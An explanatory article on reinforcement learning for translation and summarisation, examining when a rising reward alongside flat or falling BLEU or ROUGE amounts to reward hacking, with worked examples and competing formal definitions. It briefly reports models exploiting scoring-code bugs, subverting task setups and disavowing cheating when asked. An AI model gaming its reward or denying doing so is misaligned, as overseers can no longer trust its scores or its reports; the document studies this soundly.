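# Rising reward and flat or falling BLEU or ROUGE in reinforcement learning for text generation, and when this is reward hacking

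## Rewards, task metrics and quality in text generation

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers have applied this method to translation and summarisation since the mid-2010s, and it is now a standard stage in building large language models. People who train models this way usually also track the metric their field uses to report results, which is BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarisation. Both measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a text that a person wrote for the same input.

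During reinforcement learning for text generation, the reward often rises for the whole run while BLEU or ROUGE stays flat or falls. Some researchers call any such gap reward hacking, meaning roughly that the model has learned to get a high reward without writing well. Others object that BLEU and ROUGE can fall while the text improves. Deciding which explanation fits a particular run requires some knowledge of how the model was trained, where the reward came from and how the metrics are calculated.

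### Training on a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given an input $x$ (a sentence to translate, a document to summarise) and the tokens already written, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, appends it and repeats until the model emits an end marker. The probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of these steps, as Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, set out:

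$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

Supervised training raises the probability of the tokens in a target text, usually one that a person wrote. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes two reasons researchers looked for alternatives. First, the model always continues a correct text during supervised training, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Second, training improves token probabilities, while people evaluate the finished text by other measures.

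In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete texts and learns from them. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) describes writing as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each token can receive a reward, and the sum of these rewards over the text is the return, as *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) also defines it. Often, as *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes, the reward is zero for every token until the text ends, and then a single score is given for the whole text.

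Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the notation of *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), with $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

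The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over texts that the trained model writes. If the trained model is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a text, the log ratio for that text is log 10, about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ multiplies this ratio to give a penalty in units of reward, so at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for that text is 0.23.

For a fixed reward function, the optimal policy $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds against another text by $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000. This factor is the same whether the extra point came from a more accurate sentence or from a stock phrase that the scorer overrates. The objective doesn't include BLEU or ROUGE unless they are used as the reward.

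Several algorithms pursue this objective or a close relative of it, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the main ones.

- REINFORCE samples a text, subtracts a baseline (a typical reward) from its reward, and changes the text's log-probability in proportion to the difference.
- PPO, proximal policy optimisation, adds a second network that predicts the return still to come at each token, and it stops pushing a token's probability once that has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction.
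- GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, does without the second network: it samples several texts for the same input and measures how many standard deviations each reward lies from the group's mean.
- Best-of-k fine-tuning, which Lambert treats under the name rejection sampling, samples k texts, keeps the one with the highest reward and runs ordinary supervised training on it.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can amplify noise in the rewards. Four summaries with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get standardised scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four summaries with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get exactly the same standardised scores, so a difference of 0.01, which may be only noise in the scorer, counts as much in training as a difference of 0.2. Lambert notes that some researchers drop the division for a related reason, which is that it gives more weight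 to inputs on which the rewards barely vary.

Implementations also differ in how they apply the KL penalty. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward, GRPO implementations usually add it to the loss, and many recent runs that train models to reason leave it out. A curve labelled "reward" may therefore show the score before or after the penalty, and anyone comparing two runs has to find out which.

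### Where the reward comes from

The oldest choice of reward in text generation is the task metric itself, so a team that reports BLEU trains on BLEU. Gehrmann traces a line of such work from 2016 onwards in translation, image captioning and summarisation. The approach is attractive because it directly optimises the metric that the team reports. Hao and colleagues object that such rewards fit only one task, require a reference text (the human-written target) for every training input, and arrive only at the end of the sentence, so the algorithm has to determine which words contributed to them.

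A programmer can also write a score by hand, for instance by counting repeated phrases, checking the length or looking for required keywords. Researchers often add such scores to a reward to correct its flaws. By 2018, they were adding hand-written terms to counter the disfluent text that models produced when trained on word overlap.

Most training on human feedback instead uses a reward model, a neural network trained on annotators' choices between two answers to the same request. The network learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the usual approach, the gap between two scores determines the predicted share of people who would prefer the higher-scoring text. No gap means 50%, and a gap of one point means 73%. Only the gaps are meaningful because the scale has no natural zero, and a two-point gain under one reward model can't be compared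 with a two-point gain under another.

In translation, quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against its source sentence without a reference text, so a team can train on any source text it can collect. Hao and colleagues' teacher-induced reward also needs no reference texts for new inputs. They take a teacher model that has already had supervised training on the task and derive a reward for every token from the teacher's output scores, so the quality of the reward depends on the quality of the teacher.

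For open-ended writing, developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts, often against a rubric. Lambert's book reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include engaging language and no irrelevant detail. Other rubrics in the book give each criterion a weight, with negative weights for common mistakes, and the weighted total can serve as the reward. The judge can easily check the number of artefacts but has far more latitude in deciding whether the language is engaging, and a model in training will explore the full range of what the judge accepts.

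### BLEU and ROUGE worked by hand

BLEU rests on the idea that a machine translation is good insofar as it is close to a professional human one. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, measure closeness by n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 they compute the precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference text. They clip the counts: a candidate that repeats "the" seven times gets credit for no more occurrences than a single reference contains. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so a brevity penalty lowers the score when the candidate's length $c$ falls below the reference length $r$:

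$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\big(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\big)$$

The counts run over a whole test set, and most papers multiply the result by 100.

While BLEU measures precision, the basic form of ROUGE, ROUGE-N, measures recall, the share of the reference summary's n-grams that appear in the candidate. Current software usually reports the F-score, which combines recall with precision. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), the paper that introduced the measure, describes four variants, including ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The paper shows why order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-N because each shares three single words and one word pair with the reference. On ROUGE-L, the correct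 sentence scores 3/4 and the reversed one 2/4.

A slightly longer example shows how far overlap and meaning can diverge. Suppose the reference text is "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke", which has nine words. Candidate A, "Strokes were just as common with the medicine as without it", is a faithful paraphrase. Candidate B, "The drug did reduce the risk of stroke", copies the reference but leaves out "not".

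| | A: same meaning | B: opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the candidate | 11 | 8 |
| Words shared with the reference | 1 ("the") | 8 |
| Unigram precision | 1/11 = 0.09 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Unigram recall (ROUGE-1) | 1/9 = 0.11 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1/9 = 0.11 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| BLEU | 0 | 61 |

For B, the four precisions are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, with a geometric mean of 0.69. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-9/8}=0.88$, so B's BLEU score is 0.61. Candidate A shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference, so its bigram precision is zero, which makes its BLEU score zero. A scorer that strips word endings would match "strokes" to "stroke" and raise A's unigram scores slightly, but B would still rank above A. ROUGE-L gave Lin's reversed sentence a lower score, but it barely penalizes B for dropping "not".

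BLEU was designed to score whole test sets rather than single sentences, because many accidents of wording cancel over a large sample. Papineni and colleagues had 20 people rate translations of 50 Chinese sentences from 1 to 5. BLEU correlated with the ratings at 0.99 for judges who knew only English and at 0.96 for bilingual judges. Each correlation rests on only five points, three machine systems and two human translators, which differed widely in quality. The results show that BLEU could rank a weak system, a better system and a professional translator correctly. They don't show whether it can rank two versions of the same fluent model a thousand training steps apart, which is much harder and is what a reinforcement learning run requires. The same experiments suggest why it is harder. Matches of single words best tracked adequacy (whether the translation carries the content), while matches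 of longer word sequences (n-grams) tracked fluency, and Papineni and colleagues advised using longer n-grams as systems improve.

### Learned metrics and human judgment

Papineni (2002) proposed treating an automatic metric as a predictor of human judgment and grading it by its prediction error. Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings to make this prediction. BLEURT takes a candidate and a reference text and outputs a predicted rating. COMET, a translation metric, usually takes the source sentence too. MetricX, also for translation, predicts the amount of error, so a lower score is better, and an improving curve can be mistaken for a worsening one. Because these networks compare meaning as well as wording, a paraphrase like candidate A need not score near zero.

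Learned metrics and reward models are similar. Both take a text and return an estimate of how good people would find it, and Gehrmann argues that two research communities have developed the same tool while hardly citing each other. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a QE model from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark that involved picking the translation people had rated higher from pairs with close ratings. CometKiwi chose correctly in 86% of cases from English into Chinese, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o, but in only 59% from Chinese into English, against GPT-4o's 77%. Random choice would be correct in 50% of cases. Either model can therefore serve as a reward, but either will often misjudge the small differences on which late training depends.

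LLM judges have the same limits. In 2025 Gehrmann gave several of them 7,793 summaries, along with the instructions human annotators had received, and asked whether each summary was attributable to its article. The judges matched the human answer in 70 to 74% of cases, and a smaller model trained for the task correlated better with the human labels than any of them. Two of the strongest judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. They seem to respond to the same features of a text, so a second LLM judge's approval is weak evidence that the first was right. Newer models may well do better on the task, but greater ability does not by itself make their errors independent.

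Two of the three main forms of human evaluation are rating and pairwise choice. In rating, a judge gives each text a number, often from 1 to 5 and sometimes separately for adequacy and fluency. In principle, ratings allow comparison with a fixed standard, but judges use scales differently, and Papineni and colleagues complained that scores from different sites and years could hardly be compared. In pairwise choice, a judge sees two outputs and picks the better one, perhaps with a degree of preference. People find this easier than rating, but the result is purely relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may still be wrong. Wins over other late versions of a model also cannot show that any of them beats the starting model.

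Error marking takes the most work. An annotator, ideally a professional translator, highlights each faulty span, names the kind of error (omission, mistranslation, grammar) and grades its severity. In MQM, the scheme translation researchers use most, a major error typically carries a five-point penalty and a minor error a one-point penalty. An annotator who compares candidate B with its source would mark the missing "not" as a major error, however natural the sentence sounds.

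All of these forms are subject to error. Human annotators of the summaries Gehrmann used agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and non-experts overlook faults that experts catch. Gehrmann also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can produce mistakes that people find increasingly hard to detect.

### Three quantities to keep apart

The reward is the score that training maximises. The task metric is the automatic score that people usually report for the task, such as BLEU or ROUGE. Quality is how good the text is for its purpose, as careful human judges would rate it, and any measurement of it has some error. The reward and the task metric are both proxies for quality, and the same score can serve as either. COMET, for example, is the reward in some projects and the task metric in others.

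A run shows a mismatch when reward and task metric move differently during training, whatever the cause. Suppose the reward rises as a model that used to write candidate B learns to write candidate A. BLEU falls from 61 to 0, although the model has replaced a false sentence with a true one. BLEU also falls, from 100 to 61, if the reward rises as a model that used to reproduce the reference text word for word learns to write candidate B, which replaces a true sentence with a false one.

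## What has to be true before a mismatch is called reward hacking

Only the second of those two runs made the text worse, so a mismatch alone isn't enough to tell whether a run went wrong. Researchers disagree about what else must be true, and the same curves can count as reward hacking under one published definition but not under another.

Much of the later literature takes the phrase "reward hacking" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which describes solutions that are "valid in some literal sense" but don't meet the designer's intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. More recent definitions keep this idea. NIST, the US standards agency, writes of "unintended solutions that provide a high reward", and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) of an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". None of these definitions mentions a second automatic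 metric such as BLEU or ROUGE.

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) use "reward hacking" much more loosely in *KETCHUP*, where they train a small model on a teacher-induced reward. They note that the model's return and its task scores are not perfectly correlated. They say the reward "may not fully reflect the task metric such as BLEU and ROUGE", and they call this reward hacking. Taken literally, this description covers nearly every run, since hardly any reward except BLEU itself correlates perfectly with BLEU. It would also exempt a model trained directly on BLEU, although Hao and colleagues distrust that setup because BLEU may then rise without any improvement in the text. In their limitations section, Fan and colleagues use a stricter sense, in which training improves the proxy reward (a reward that stands in for quality) but makes the output worse by true human preference.

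Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, say that reward hacking commonly means a proxy reward increases while the true reward "decreases or stays stable". Their working definition also requires the low-quality outputs to show undesirable patterns. They prefer "gaming" because "hacking" also covers tampering, in which a system changes the reward itself, for instance by running code to rewrite it. The distinction rarely matters in disputes over BLEU and ROUGE, because a translation model that can only output words has no access to the scorer's code, but it matters more for agents that run programs.

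### Three outputs and three stages of training

To compare the definitions, suppose a model can respond to one input in only three ways. Output A is adequate and close to the reference text. Output B is a better paraphrase that shares fewer words with the reference. Output C is a string of stock phrases that the reward overrates.

| | Reward | Quality | Task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
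| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Training changes only how often the model writes each output, and each average below is the sum of the scores weighted by those probabilities.

| | Probability of A, B, C | Reward | Quality | Task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6, 0.399, 0.001 | 0.640 | 0.739 | 0.360 |
| Midway model | 0.3, 0.699, 0.001 | 0.670 | 0.769 | 0.330 |
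| Late model | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 0.835 | 0.305 | 0.200 |

Someone who logs only the reward and the task metric sees the same pattern at both later stages, but the midway model writes better text than the starting model, while the late model mostly writes C. Both would be reward hacking according to Fan and colleagues' remark about BLEU and ROUGE, but only the late model would be under Pang and colleagues' definitions.

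### Skalse's definition: two rewards that can come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. (The conference version has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, though its abstract still defines "reward hacking".) A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means its probabilities over next tokens, and $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R_i$. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

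$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a change that raises the reward but leaves quality exactly flat does not make a pair hackable.

In the example, let $R_1$ be the reward and $R_2$ the quality. If $\Pi$ contains only the starting and midway models, the pair is unhackable, because both scores rise from the starting model to the midway one. Adding the late model to $\Pi$ makes the pair hackable. Hackability is therefore a property of two reward functions and a set of policies, not of any one trained model.

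Skalse and colleagues then show that unhackability is a strict condition. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. If the set contains an open set of policies (roughly, some policy together with every slight adjustment of its probabilities), two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. This still holds when only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward are considered, because that set also contains an open set.

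The result follows because expected reward is a weighted sum, so even small errors can make a scorer hackable. For example, a much better scorer might give A 0.7, B 0.8 and C 0.0, which ranks the three outputs correctly and is wrong only in scoring C 0.1 too low. If a model's probabilities for A, B and C move from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.95, 0.05 and 0, its expected reward rises from 0.700 to 0.705 while its expected quality falls from 0.710 to 0.705, so this scorer is still hackable with respect to quality.

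The original paper stated that every finite set of at least two distinct policies, such as the saved checkpoints of a run, has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. The original version fails for two policies because a second reward can only rank them the same way and be equivalent, rank them the opposite way and be hackable, or tie them and be trivial. Even where the corrected theorem holds, it guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the reward that a team trained on may not be one.

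Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with low reward and high quality counts as much as one with high reward and low quality, although training on the reward is unlikely to find the first kind. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the hackability of a pair does not determine whether a particular trained policy performs well or badly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the formal definition as a regime in which optimising the proxy strictly lowers true performance. That is stronger than the condition above, which requires only that such a fall is possible somewhere in the set.

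### Laidlaw's definition: a good proxy and a worse result

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets two requirements for a definition of reward hacking that applies to realistic rewards. First, the definition should exclude rewards that were never reasonable. Training on the negative of the true reward makes the true reward fall, for example, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy. Second, the definition should set a threshold, because a run that ends in mediocre outputs has not necessarily hacked anything. The paper uses a base policy, usually the starting model in language-model training, both to judge whether a reward is reasonable and to set the threshold.

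Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $R$ for the true reward, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ for the distribution of states and actions that the base policy produces. For single responses, a state is a prompt and an action is a whole response. The proxy is a correlated proxy if, with $\sigma$ for standard deviations under $\mu_{\text{base}}$,

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]>0.$$

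Given such a proxy, reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde R$ does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R).$$

The proxy is hackable if some policy with the highest attainable proxy reward meets this condition.

In the example, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.85 under the starting model, so the reward is a correlated proxy. The midway model is not reward hacking because its quality of 0.769 is higher than the starting model's 0.739. The late model is reward hacking because its quality has fallen below the starting model's, to 0.305. The proxy was hackable from the start because the policy with the highest reward always writes C and has a quality of 0.1. Among the late model's own outputs, the correlation between reward and quality is about −0.96.

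Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five settings. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, and unconstrained training on the proxy pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. In the language-model setting, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true reward was low total commuting time. The trained cars blocked motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

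*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It is certainly closer to what a person judging a run wants to know, but its result depends heavily on the base policy. Suppose training stops with the model writing A, B and C with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Quality is then 0.755, lower than it was midway but still above the starting model, so this does not count as hacking under the definition, even though C has gone from one output in a thousand to one in twenty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares successive stages instead. A step that raises the reward and lowers quality is a sign of overoptimisation, meaning training has passed the point where further reward gains lower quality.

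The correlation requirement can also exclude a clear exploit. If the starting model had written A, B and C with probabilities of 0.59, 0.39 and 0.02, the correlation would have been about −0.15. The reward would not have been a correlated proxy, so the late model's behavior would not have been called reward hacking, even though the scorer would have the same flaw.

| Use of the term | Midway model | Late model |
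|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, on BLEU and ROUGE | Hacking | Hacking |
| Fan and colleagues, in their limitations section | Not hacking | Hacking |
| Pang and colleagues | Not gaming | Gaming |
| Skalse and colleagues, each model paired with the starting model | Pair unhackable | Pair hackable |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Not hacking | Hacking |

Four of the five rows depend on quality and give the same answers. Substituting the task metric for quality doesn't justify the broad use of "reward hacking" either. Under the starting model, the metric correlates with quality at about −0.86, because B is the better text but is further from the reference.

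### Goodhart's law

These definitions formalise an older observation. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it as a means of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A correlation of 0.85 on the starting model's texts may not hold after training, because training on the reward changes which texts the model writes.

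David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them.

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy differs from the goal, so choosing the highest scores also selects for the difference. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly.
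- In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves beyond the range in which the correlation held. The late model's shift to C, which the starting model almost never wrote, is an example.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal go together without one producing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.
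- In adversarial Goodhart, the system being scored actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022 the same paper judged its models too weak for this. By June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) was describing models that exploited bugs in the code that scored them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that whether the goal collapses depends on the errors in the proxy, although people often quote the law as if collapse were certain. The paper treats the proxy as the goal plus an error, keeps only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold $m$, and examines how the goal changes as $m$ rises. It calls the law benign if the goal keeps improving towards its maximum while its correlation with the proxy disappears, weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls towards its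 minimum.

The benign case arises when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. With variances $a$ for the goal and $b$ for the error, and covariance $c$, the expected goal among the surviving outputs grows like

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

If the error is independent of the goal and has half its variance, the factor is 2/3. Raising the proxy threshold by three points then raises the expected goal by about two, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among samples above the threshold tends to zero. The goal can therefore improve steadily despite an imperfect correlation, which is another reason to reject imperfect correlation as a test for hacking. Extreme errors are the dangerous case. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy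 and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

### Whether flat quality is enough

If the reward rises and careful judges find the text no better and no worse, Pang and colleagues would count this as reward hacking. The formal definitions by Skalse and colleagues and by Laidlaw and colleagues would exclude it because both require quality to fall.

Wahi gives a good reason to count at least some flat cases as reward hacking. An automated optimiser revised the prompt of a system that identified defects and explained its findings. The share of explanations that an LLM judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the precision of the defect identification did not change. The system earned more reward without doing the job better, and it would be odd to call this reward hacking only if the system had also done the job worse.

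But quality can stay flat for other reasons. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) separates reward errors that can lead to hacking from those that only slow learning. If a bad output earns more than the starting model's average reward but less than the best output does, training can stall near it for a while before moving on. The evaluation may also have been too small to detect a gain.

Proxy failure is a useful name for any run in which the reward rises while quality stays flat or falls, whatever the reason. Reward hacking is proxy failure in which the outputs gain features that the reward scores too highly. A run with flat quality therefore counts as reward hacking if someone can show which features those are, as Wahi could with the judge's vocabulary.

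### Whether there must be an identifiable flaw

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of at least one state and action for which the proxy reward greatly exceeds the true reward. C meets this condition, with a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.1, so the example would contain reward hacking before training began, and would still contain it if the model never wrote C again. This definition is useful for describing a vulnerable scorer, but not for distinguishing a good training run from a bad one.

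Quality can fall without any exploit of a flaw in the scorer, so a fall in quality alone does not establish reward hacking. Wahi reports an incident in which corrupted labels led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt, and classes it as a loss of capability, separate from the exploitation of the judge's vocabulary. The two problems also need different remedies, and a team that mistakes damaged data for hacking may spend weeks repairing a scorer that works.

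MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar outputs that didn't. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI fine-tuned new models on those outputs, which spread the behavior further. This flaw is clear because an investigator can name the feature, count it at each checkpoint and compare the scores of similar texts with and without it.

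A flaw can be present before anyone finds it, because the requirement concerns what the outputs gained. This answers the strongest objection to requiring a flaw, which is that the label then seems to depend on how hard people have looked. Until someone finds the flaw, the evidence supports calling the result a "proxy failure", and whether the run was also reward hacking remains open. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* adds that nobody can diagnose this kind of hacking from the model alone, because it depends on the model, the reward it trained on and the true reward together. For example, a clumsy phrase in a translation is evidence of hacking only if it raised the reward.

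### Whether intent matters

METR found that recent models exploited flaws in scoring code or subverted the task set-up, showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Cases like these have led some readers to think of reward hacking as a kind of dishonesty, but that description hardly fits a translation model that overuses one phrase.

The LessWrong post traces the confusion to the use of "reward hacking" for two phenomena. In misspecified-reward exploitation, reinforcement learning reinforces undesired behaviour that scores highly. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its instructions. The two often coincide, but a model can cheat on a task it was never trained on, and it can learn a rewarded mannerism while following all its instructions. Disputes about BLEU and ROUGE during training almost always concern misspecified-reward exploitation.

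That kind does not require awareness. An update that makes high-scoring outputs more likely will spread a phrase that the scorer overrates, whether or not the model represents the scorer, and Wahi does not require the optimiser to understand the defect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also defines reward hacking as exploiting a misspecified reward to gain high reward, and discusses situationally aware reward hacking under a separate heading.

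The designer's intent matters. DeepMind (2020) observes that if the aim is only to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given objective, an agent that finds a loophole has succeeded. Similarly, a model that achieves high BLEU by copying stock phrases is reward hacking only if the researcher was using BLEU as a proxy for something else, and not if the researcher wanted high BLEU itself, perhaps to study the metric.

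### What "true reward" means when judges disagree

In the three-output example, the quality of each output is a known number. For real text, Pang and colleagues say that human judgment often provides the true reward, but they warn that a given group of annotators may favour one variety of a language over another that is just as good. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that even human annotators disagree substantially about creative work.

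Suppose a second group of judges prefers A to B and rates the three outputs 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. For them, quality falls from 0.759 to 0.729 between the starting model and the midway model, while for the original judges it rises from 0.739 to 0.769. Averaged over both groups, quality is 0.749 at both stages. Under a definition that accepts flat quality, the midway model's behaviour would count as gaming, although half of the judges think the text has improved. The label is therefore doubtful when judges disagree about whether the model's changes improved the text. It is not doubtful for the late model, because both groups dislike the result: the original judges put its quality at 0.305 and the new ones at 0.285.

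Researchers often avoid the problem by using another model's score as the true reward. The fall from 16.37 to 9.16 that Laidlaw and colleagues measured was in the score of a larger reward model, which they treated as the truth. They did not train a policy directly on that model because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. The result still shows that one scorer's ratings diverged from those of a more robust one, but it does not measure how far human opinion of the text fell. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. For a disputed run, that means reporting who the judges were, what instructions they received and how often they agreed.

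### The cases side by side

The table classifies runs by how each quantity changes relative to the starting model. It assumes that the changes are real and the judges broadly agree about quality.

| Reward | Task metric | Quality | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | No mismatch and no proxy failure |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Proxy failure without a mismatch, as can happen when the reward is BLEU itself |
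| Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | Mismatch without proxy failure, as in the midway model |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat | Mismatch and proxy failure; reward hacking if the outputs gained an overrated feature |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Falls | Mismatch and proxy failure; reward hacking on the same condition, as in the late model |
| Flat or falls | Any direction | Rises | The reward missed an improvement |
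| Flat or falls | Any direction | Flat or falls | Training failed to raise the reward, so neither label applies |

BLEU or ROUGE can rise or fall whether or not the reward has failed as a proxy for quality, so the direction of the score alone can't show whether a mismatch is reward hacking. A falling score is a reason to measure quality directly, which is still necessary when the score rises.

An exploit can be present from the start, as Wahi notes, and none of these rows would show it. If supervised training has already taught the model phrases that the scorer rewards, the reward may start high and stay there, and the problem can then be found only by examining the texts.

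## Is the mismatch real? Noise, control runs and a worked case

A mismatch needs an explanation only if it is real. A fall of a few tenths of a BLEU point can come from the decoding settings, the random seed, the choice of test sentences or the rule for picking a checkpoint. A large, repeatable change may also be unrelated to what the reward measures, because training alters a model's outputs even when the reward is pure noise.

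### Scoring the same texts twice

Training software usually logs the reward on texts that the model samples at random for its training inputs. BLEU and ROUGE usually score texts that the model generates for held-out inputs by greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) or beam search (carrying forward several of the most probable partial texts). The two curves then describe different texts, so they can diverge even if the two scores would agree on any given text. An easy fix is to generate one set of outputs for held-out inputs at every checkpoint and score it with both the reward and the metric.

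Decoding can affect BLEU as much as training does. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) trained a German–English model with BLEU as the reward and measured BLEU under several decoding settings.

| | Greedy decoding | Beam search, five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.49 | 34.12 |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.84 | 34.24 |

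Training raised the score by 0.35 points under greedy decoding and 0.12 under beam search. Comparing the trained model's greedy output with the starting model's beam-search output would instead show a fall of 0.28.

The starting model needs to be evaluated as carefully as the trained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning against official or standardised scores for the same starting models. Most of the papers had reported baselines that were too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a correctly evaluated starting model. Ordinary fixes such as the recommended sampling temperature, a longer output limit and a prompt that showed the expected answer format closed the gap. The papers dealt with mathematics, but the same problem can occur in summarisation. If training mainly teaches a summariser to write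 one sentence instead of four, a prompt asking for one sentence might have raised ROUGE as much.

### Seeds, test sentences and checkpoints

Runs that differ only in random seed sample different texts and end with different models. Kiegeland and Kreutzer ran each experiment three times. With the plain algorithm, the standard deviation of greedy BLEU was 0.05 when they kept the model in its original domain and 0.73 when they adapted it to a new one. You therefore can't reliably estimate the spread in one project from the spread in another.

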